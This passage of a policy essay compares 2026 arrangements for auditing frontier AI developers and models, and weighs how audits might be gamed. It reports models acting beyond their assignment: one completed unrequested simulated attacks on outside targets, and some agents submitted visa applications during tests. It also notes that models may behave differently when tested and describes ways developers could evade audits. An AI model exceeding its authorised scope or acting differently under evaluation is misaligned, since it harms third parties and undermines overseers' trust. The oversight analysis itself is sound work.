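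California's register of AI auditors is something like the regime for American accountants after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the accountants' oversight board also inspects firms regularly, while the register depends more on someone noticing a violation. Licensed accountants who audit AI companies can avoid some of the register's rules, and their existing state board would then investigate complaints about them.

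### Reports without auditors in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same size thresholds as Illinois but does not require an outside audit. According to Davis Polk, large developers must instead publish and follow safety frameworks, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

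An office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the final amendments, says the office will evaluate large developers. These evaluations could become a form of state audit, but that depends largely on how the department uses its powers, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad. Penalties are capped at the same amounts as in Illinois.

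Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 while complaining that its duties were not specific enough. In March 2026, she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's transparency law.

### A one-page accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments.

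Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would then check the monitoring again. Both would report to an independent committee of the company's board, which would make sure problems were fixed.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as asking an outside auditor to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". The auditor therefore judges the company against its own intentions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single way of testing. The companies are to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

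None of the four commitments mentions publishing the auditor's findings, and breaking a commitment carries no penalty. Trump called the principles "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

After the companies met administration officials to discuss the accord, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that they had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aimed to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord. If they keep to these dates, the largest American developers will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

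The government may also ask more of developers. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, and Clayton has said it is considering mandatory incident reporting.

### Governments that test models

An executive order of June 2026 set up something closer to a model audit. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for cybersecurity and national security, and presents it as a continuation of the pre-release testing promises that developers made to the Biden White House in 2023. Under the order, the government asks for access to advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026)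 reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models that developers share before release. No British law requires them to share models, and the institute cannot block a release. Its staff choose the tests and the public pays for them, so developers have no fee to withhold. But developers decide when to hand over a model, and can stop sharing models if they dislike the results.

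The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent.

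All the attacks took place in a simulation, and the public version has filters that the tested one did not. The result therefore describes the model's tendencies rather than what an ordinary customer would see. The institute reported it on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have known earlier, but the report came too late to help anyone deciding whether to use the model in its first weeks.

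### Powers in Brussels

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act (2024) that cover general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model without the developer's permission, or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

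Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 200 times the highest penalty in Illinois.

These powers are investigative, and the Act does not require every model to pass a Commission evaluation before release. The Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's own information is inadequate, or when it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market, so a developer cannot be sure whether or when an evaluation will happen. The Act treats chatbots and other general-purpose models separately from "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, which have their own conformity assessments.

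A developer can show that it meets its duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and generally calls for independent outside evaluation before release, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators without success.

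The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic said the code promoted transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed with reservations, warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and that some requirements might expose trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act required. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected that the rest, especially the part on copyright, was harmful to innovation. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

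### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to have embedded third-party evaluators, an arrangement with no fixed visit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

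An evaluator who works inside a company could examine both the models and the people making them. She might learn that a team had run a safety test four times and reported only the best result. Someone who receives a finished model would struggle to discover this. If she is there all year, the company also has no scheduled audit to prepare for.

A company that chooses the evaluators, pays them and can end their access has much the same power over them as a client has over an ordinary auditor. It also matters whether the evaluators may publish their findings and whether anyone must act if they object to a release. A promise to admit evaluators does not by itself settle these terms, and no law requires either company to keep it.

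### The arrangements side by side

The first table compares who and what the main arrangements cover. It leaves out the embedded evaluators, whose terms are harder to compare.

| Arrangement | Who is covered | What is examined | Does the developer know the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m | The company | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developers that choose an audit, and their auditors | Mainly the company; verification organisations may also assess models | Yes, it arranges the audit |
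| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with most duties for those above $500m | The company's frameworks and reports | No outside audit required |
| White House accord | Six signatories | The company | Yes, it arranges the audit |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that agree | The model | Yes, it hands over the model |
| European Commission | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | Either | Not necessarily |

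The second shows who controls the audit and what can come of it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What becomes public | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | A lawsuit by the state, with penalties up to $3m |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer | Criteria for auditors and a register of them | No set penalty for a failed audit; auditors can lose their status for misconduct |
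| New York RAISE Act | No outside auditor | The developer's framework and transparency reports | Penalties up to $3m for breaking the law |
| White House accord | The developer | No commitment to publish findings | The board committee sees that problems are fixed |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Some test results | The developer decides |
| European Commission | The Commission chooses | Trade secrets stay confidential | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |

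The developer can choose its own auditor in three of the six. Only the Commission can take a model off the market, and it can do so before or after release.

### When a check goes badly

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but held it back because its own tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Reuters (2026) relayed the news in late September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

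OpenAI examined its own model and no outsider ordered the delay, so this was not an audit. But it does show that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release after a bad result. How much the delay hurt OpenAI is hard to judge from outside. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and releasing a model that went beyond its instructions might have hurt it more.

Developers can also release a model to only some customers. In June 2026, according to Fortune, Anthropic was limiting its model Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and had just added another 150 organisations. An audit "before release" could therefore mean before the first partner gets the model or before the public does, by which time hundreds of organisations might have been using it for months.

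Some harm can happen before either date. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. Clayton said the government immediately told the company to help those affected patch their systems and to prevent it from happening again. An audit just before release would have come too late to prevent this. Illinois will require large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally, usually every three months. But its rules on reporting individual incidents mostly concern deaths, injuries and loss of control, so the incomplete visa applications would probably not count.

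A developer that finds its own standard too restrictive can change it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor (2026) reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports.

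If Anthropic had lacked adequate safeguards for a new model while a rival was close behind, going ahead would have broken its pledge under the old policy, and auditors of the company should have reported the breach. The same decision could pass under the new policy. An audit of the model would give the same result under either policy, because changing the policy would not make the model safer or more dangerous.

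Illinois allows a developer to change its framework, but the developer must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons. The public could then compare the old and new versions, while the auditor would continue to check whether the company had followed the framework in effect.

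## Which findings carry over to AI developers

No study has yet measured whether audits change which AI developers stay in business or who founds new ones, because the audits are too recent and the companies too few. Any claim about selection among developers therefore relies on studies of mayors, factories and website owners, and is reliable only to the extent that developers resemble those groups.

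### A date the developer chooses

Puerto Rico's mayors could predict their next audit from the comptroller's list. An AI developer has even more warning of a pre-release audit, because it picks the release date. It could move staff onto safety work for the month of the audit and back the day after.

How much safety work can lapse after an audit depends on the kind of work. If a developer leaves papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, the benefit lasts until someone trains the model further. Filters that block dangerous requests and staff who watch for misuse cost money every day, and a developer can cut back on them after passing the audit.

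Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They also worry about developers knowing the test questions, so they want companies to promise not to train on an auditor's test material. They suggest that auditors plant marked data in that material to show later whether any company has trained on it. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

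Puerto Rico's pattern of good conduct before a known audit and worse conduct later could therefore easily appear among AI developers.

### Releases fail and companies stay

Voters who read a bad audit report can replace the mayor, but they have no such power over an AI developer. When a model does badly in a check, its developer usually reworks or delays it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and keeps selling the previous one. Checks therefore affect which models are released more than which companies stay in business, and the managers who approved a bad model can submit another.

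Letting developers resubmit a failed model weakens a test. Suppose each version of a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing, independent of the others. If its developer submits five superficially different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 41 per cent. Auditors can limit this by counting earlier failures and asking what has changed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors retest a corrected system and check that the correction has not caused related problems.

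Customers can switch to a rival developer, and businesses probably would if a model leaked their data. They would have less reason to switch if the model helped a stranger plan an attack. Some developers also have few customers to lose. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize selling products.

If a developer left the market, few others could take its place, so a single departure could decide whether audits improved the market. Suppose five leading developers have equal shares and two are careless. If audits drive out a careless one and its customers spread evenly among the rest, the careless share falls from 40 to 25 per cent. If the cost of audits drives out a careful one instead, the careless share rises to 50 per cent.

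Some customers might also go to developers that no outsider has checked. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. Audits that sent customers to such developers could make the market as a whole less safe, even if every American developer passed.

### What a failure costs

Researchers attributed most of the fall in corruption in Brazil to the fear of legal action, which could end a mayor's career. For AI developers, the consequences of failure depend heavily on location.

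Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue expects to earn 1 per cent more next year, or $200 million, if it skips some safety work and releases a model early. The highest penalty in Illinois, $3 million, would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. The European Union's maximum for the same company is $600 million, which would deter it if the chance of paying it were above one in three.

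Commercial pressure could add to these penalties. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI services they buy, especially for health and defence. They also expect businesses to prefer audited models once it is clear who has to pay for harm caused by AI. For now, a developer in the United States risks much less from a bad audit than a Brazilian mayor did.

### Choosing the auditor

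The findings on firms that pick their own auditors carry over most directly, because American developers mostly do the same and can refuse an audit until 2028.

Kalkar and colleagues draw a parallel with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get the top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency took them to another, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

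An evaluator who takes no money may still soften a report. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a developer's goodwill to see its next model. Developers can also stay out of voluntary schemes. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways of governing AI systems in use, concludes that voluntary rules create a minimum standard that binds only the companies that sign.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a system in which the government licenses several private regulators and developers can switch between them. Developers would compare the regulators on cost and efficiency, but a lenient regulator may look efficient to a developer in a hurry. The framework suggests requiring the regulators' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry. Those rules would reduce conflicts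 of interest but would not stop a developer from switching to the most lenient regulator.

Working inside a company can also expose evaluators to pressure from its management. Boeing's employees certified parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator, and by the time of the crashes in 2018 and 2019, the company was approving 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39 per cent of these employees felt undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared the consequences of reporting safety concerns. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could face similar pressure.

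### One bad release

Illinois's audits will be annual, whereas Puerto Rico's mayors went years between audits. In the earlier example of a hundred officials, an announced audit did its harm in the terms of office that no audit covered. By the same reasoning, frequent audits should make it matter less who runs the AI companies.

This reasoning works for theft because the damage adds up gradually. A mayor who steals in one term out of ten does roughly a tenth as much damage as one who steals in every term. But a developer's worst release could do more harm than all its other releases combined.

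Suppose one developer takes a 1 per cent risk of disaster with each of 20 models. Its chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent. A second developer takes no risk with the 19 models that auditors see and a 20 per cent risk with one that it uses only internally. The second developer has a perfect audit record but is slightly more likely to cause a disaster.

Some lapses also cannot be undone. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot get the copies back.

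Most of the studies of officials measure average misconduct. Audits of AI developers could lower that average and still fail to prevent the one release that does the most harm.

### Developers who are good at passing

There is a serious argument that audits would favour the wrong developers, partly because auditors can see so little. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and call the costs very uncertain.

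| Level | Possible cost | What auditors could detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | $1m or more | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | Long-running concealment and undisclosed systems |
| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
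| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. For the next few years, then, auditors could catch a sloppy developer but would probably miss a deceptive one. The sloppy developer would lose time and might lose customers to the deceptive one. A developer that volunteered information about its problems might also get a worse report than one that hid them.

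Rules with several requirements give developers another way to pass, which is to mix non-compliant services at random. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test can keep every non-compliant provider out of a market and still make it worthwhile for every compliant one to enter only if every random mixture of non-compliant services is also non-compliant. A checklist of requirements usually doesn't meet this condition.

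For example, suppose a service passes only if it gives dangerous answers to fewer than 6 per cent of test questions about hacking and fewer than 6 per cent of those about biology. One model gives dangerous answers to 10 per cent of the hacking questions and none of the biology questions, and another does the reverse, so each would fail on its own. If the company sends each question to either model with equal probability, the service gives dangerous answers to about 5 per cent of the questions on each subject and passes, though neither model has improved.

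Under Singh and colleagues' scheme, the regulator could block this trick only by excluding every service whose two rates add up to 6 per cent or more, which would shut out an honest developer that scored 4 per cent on each. The trick could be dangerous because someone seeking help with an attack could repeat a question until the weaker model answered it.

Audits also cost small companies proportionately more. A $600,000 audit would cost a start-up with annual revenue of $5 million 12 per cent of that revenue. A $1 million audit would cost a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold 0.2 per cent. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups might not launch products if they could not manage even the lightest audit. The Illinois threshold exempts these start-ups from the legal duty to be audited, but their customers may still require an audit.

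### Developers who are careful

The opposite argument is that audits could help a careful developer prove that it is careful. This is otherwise difficult, because two companies can publish the same safety policy when only one of them follows it. A second-level audit could repeat their tests and check whether each company had obeyed its own rules before releasing a model. A company that had published only its best results would then look worse than one that had followed its policy.

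Customers might pay more for a safer AI model. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), they do so because businesses that build products on an AI model bear some of the cost when it goes wrong. In the same economic model, audits backed by fines increase investment in safety, but they also reduce the profits from using AI and may slow its adoption.

Audits may also discourage reckless people from starting at all, but mainly before they have paid to train a model. Suppose training costs $200 million, an audit costs $1 million and a release is worth $1 billion. Someone planning a careless model will go ahead only if he expects at least a 20 per cent chance of passing. Once he has spent the training money, a chance of just over 0.1 per cent makes the model worth submitting. The audit would therefore have to be strict, and known to be strict, before the developer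 paid for training.

Both cases could be right about different developers. Audits that are feasible now would reward careful developers over careless ones, but they would do much less to distinguish careful developers from deceitful ones. Nobody has measured how much of the danger comes from carelessness and how much from deceit.

### Companies that watch the regulator

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a market in which the government sets safety targets and every AI company must hire a licensed private regulator. A good regulator pays for effective tests, while a poor one saves the money and detects nothing. Companies know which kind of regulator they have before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some are never safe, and some, which resemble corruptible officials, are safe only under a good regulator.

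Unsafe companies work faster, so they usually reach the market first, but they risk a disaster. In the main examples, a good regulator catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one. Against a single safe rival, the slowed company still wins the race a third of the time. Bova and colleagues think that barring a powerful company altogether is usually unrealistic, and point to Microsoft, which stayed in its markets after facing legal action for anti-competitive behaviour.

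The result depends on how the government pays the regulators. Suppose effective tests cost 1 and the government offers 1.2. If it pays only when a regulator catches an unsafe company, a good regulator earns nothing from conditional companies, because they behave while it is watching. It loses the 1 it spent on tests, while a poor regulator breaks even. Regulators therefore stop paying for effective tests, and the companies become unsafe.

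Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator and taking the money back from any that missed unsafe conduct. A good regulator with conditional companies then keeps 0.2, and a poor one returns everything. This works only if the government can find out what the regulators missed.

The model is mostly about discipline. Its companies never close, and they change by copying others that earn more. But it suggests why regulation might fail to favour companies that are always safe. Under good regulators, a conditional company behaves and earns exactly as an always-safe one does, so other companies have no reason to copy one rather than the other. If the regulators get worse in a market where recklessness is profitable, the conditional company earns more. Good regulation could therefore keep companies safe for years without making the always-safe kind more common.

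The calculations assume 50 companies and 50 regulators, far more than exist at the frontier of AI, and they leave out collusion between them. Bova and colleagues also compare this market with direct government regulation that is equally good at detecting unsafe conduct. Direct regulation prevents more unsafe conduct, but it also slows companies down when society would gain from speed.

That drawback depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the basic model, only the reckless company does. Bova and colleagues find that over-regulation stops being an important concern if disasters also do great harm to outsiders. That case seems closer to the risks that Illinois's law is meant to address.

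### Checks without warning

Brazil's audit lottery and the dirtier air on America's unmonitored days both suggest that inspectors should hide the date of a check. They cannot hide the date of a check just before a release, because the developer knows when its model is ready. They could choose releases at random, but Bova and colleagues note that spot checks, though sensible in airline security, would sometimes mean skipping an audit that an AI system needed. Since one release could do so much harm, surprise checks are better as an addition to a guaranteed audit of every release than as a replacement for it.

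Auditors could arrive without warning between releases, or test a model through an ordinary account, as a mystery shopper would. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only in their highest level of audit, but testing through ordinary accounts is possible now. They point out that a test of how a company handles misuse is less useful if the company gives the tester special treatment. Testers who use ordinary accounts may have to break the company's terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for those who act in good faith.

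### Checks after release

In Puerto Rico, most of the improvement before an election had disappeared by the next audit, which is a good reason to keep checking after a pass. Brundage and colleagues propose approvals that lapse automatically when a developer makes an important change. At their second level and above, auditors would also confirm that the model on sale was the one they had tested. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version and use, followed by incident monitoring.

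Such checks could catch a developer that weakened its filters after an audit, the kind of lapse that the evidence on officials suggests. They would do little about a model whose weights the public had already copied, so regulators would have to rely almost entirely on the check before release for those models.

### Auditors whom someone else assigns and pays

The most direct evidence supports assigning auditors centrally. It comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, which tested central assignment only as part of a package.

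Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar package for AI. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the auditors. A reserve would cover repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original auditors could block its use. An oversight body would review a random sample of audits. American drug companies already pay fees towards the government's review of their products.

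A shortage of auditors is the main practical obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. If only three organisations could test for biological risks, a developer could probably guess who was coming and try to win them over in advance.

Assigning auditors centrally does not end the problem, since China's cities still bought from the companies that ran their air monitors. An AI developer could likewise offer its auditor consulting work, so Kalkar and colleagues would ban auditors from selling advice to companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways of paying auditors, but they recommend none in particular because there is so little evidence on which works best.

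### Penalties after a pass

If the only penalty for a bad audit is a delayed release, the developer has less to fear once the model is out. In Brazil, past audits seem to have restrained even mayors who could not run again, probably because a court could still convict them. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that a developer who misled an auditor could still be penalized years later, even if it had withdrawn the model by then. This could also deter concealment that auditors would miss, as long as it might still be exposed, for example by a whistleblower.

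The mayors in Brazil faced punishment personally, which weakens the comparison with AI developers. A fine on a company may not worry a manager who expects to leave before anyone discovers the problem. Penalizing people who sign false statements to auditors would be closer to what worked in Brazil.

Some new laws do the opposite and give companies some legal protection after they pass an audit. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five approved auditors. As in California, companies that pass can use the result as evidence if someone sues them. This protection gives developers a reason to volunteer, but it also reduces the legal risk they face later. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit would make almost everyone worse off. A law could avoid much of this problem by withdrawing the protection from any developer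 that misleads its auditor.

### A test with real companies

The new audit rules start at different times and cover companies of different sizes, so researchers will be able to compare developers that have auditors with developers that do not, both across companies and over time. Comparing Illinois with other states would not work, because developers usually release a model across the whole country at once.

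Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in July 2026. It would require audits of very large developers every six months, which would add another change to study.

| Change | Possible comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the White House accord hire auditors by the end of 2026 | Large developers that did not sign | Companies chose whether to sign |
| Illinois requires audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue below $500m | Larger companies differ in other ways |
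| A growing developer passes $500m after 2028 | The same developer before and after, and others still below | Growth itself changes a company |
| Congress passes the FRONTIER AI Act | The same developers when audits were annual | The bill may never become law |

The accord complicates the test in Illinois because its signatories may already have auditors by then. If they do, the law will mostly test the effect of making audits compulsory and partly public. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, so their response could be more informative if they train models large enough for the law to cover.

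The small number of companies is harder to overcome. Suppose researchers compare three audited developers with three others, and all three audited ones improve more than any of the rest. That would happen by chance one time in 20, and no clearer ranking is possible with six companies. Counting each release separately would not solve this, because models from the same company have a lot in common.

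A regulator could get stronger evidence by retesting randomly chosen releases without warning. Comparing each retested model's announced and unannounced results would show whether conduct lapses after an audit. This would measure how well audits discipline companies, but to measure selection, researchers would still have to follow companies for years to see which ones grew and which left the market.

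The thresholds may also reveal which developers avoid audits. An unusual number of models just below the size that Illinois's law covers would suggest that some developers were keeping their models small to escape it. Researchers could not tell whether those developers were careless or merely short of money without an earlier measure of their conduct.

To study selection, researchers would need:

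- results from the same safety tests, run through ordinary accounts before 2028 and at unpredictable times afterwards;
- a list of the models that each developer submitted, delayed, withdrew or kept for internal use;
- each developer's market share over time, and where the customers of departing developers went;
- incidents that came to light later, whoever discovered them;
- full audit reports, with the names of auditors whom developers had dropped.

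Audits would be helping developers that behave only when watched to survive if those with good announced results and poor unannounced ones kept more of their customers than they would have without audits. They would be favouring developers that hide problems if those with clean reports and serious hidden incidents grew faster than their rivals. They would be driving away careful developers if those with good results before 2028 left more often than those with bad results, and developers not covered by the law showed no such pattern.

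The tests from before 2028 are the most urgent part, because developers withdraw old models and outsiders cannot test them afterward.
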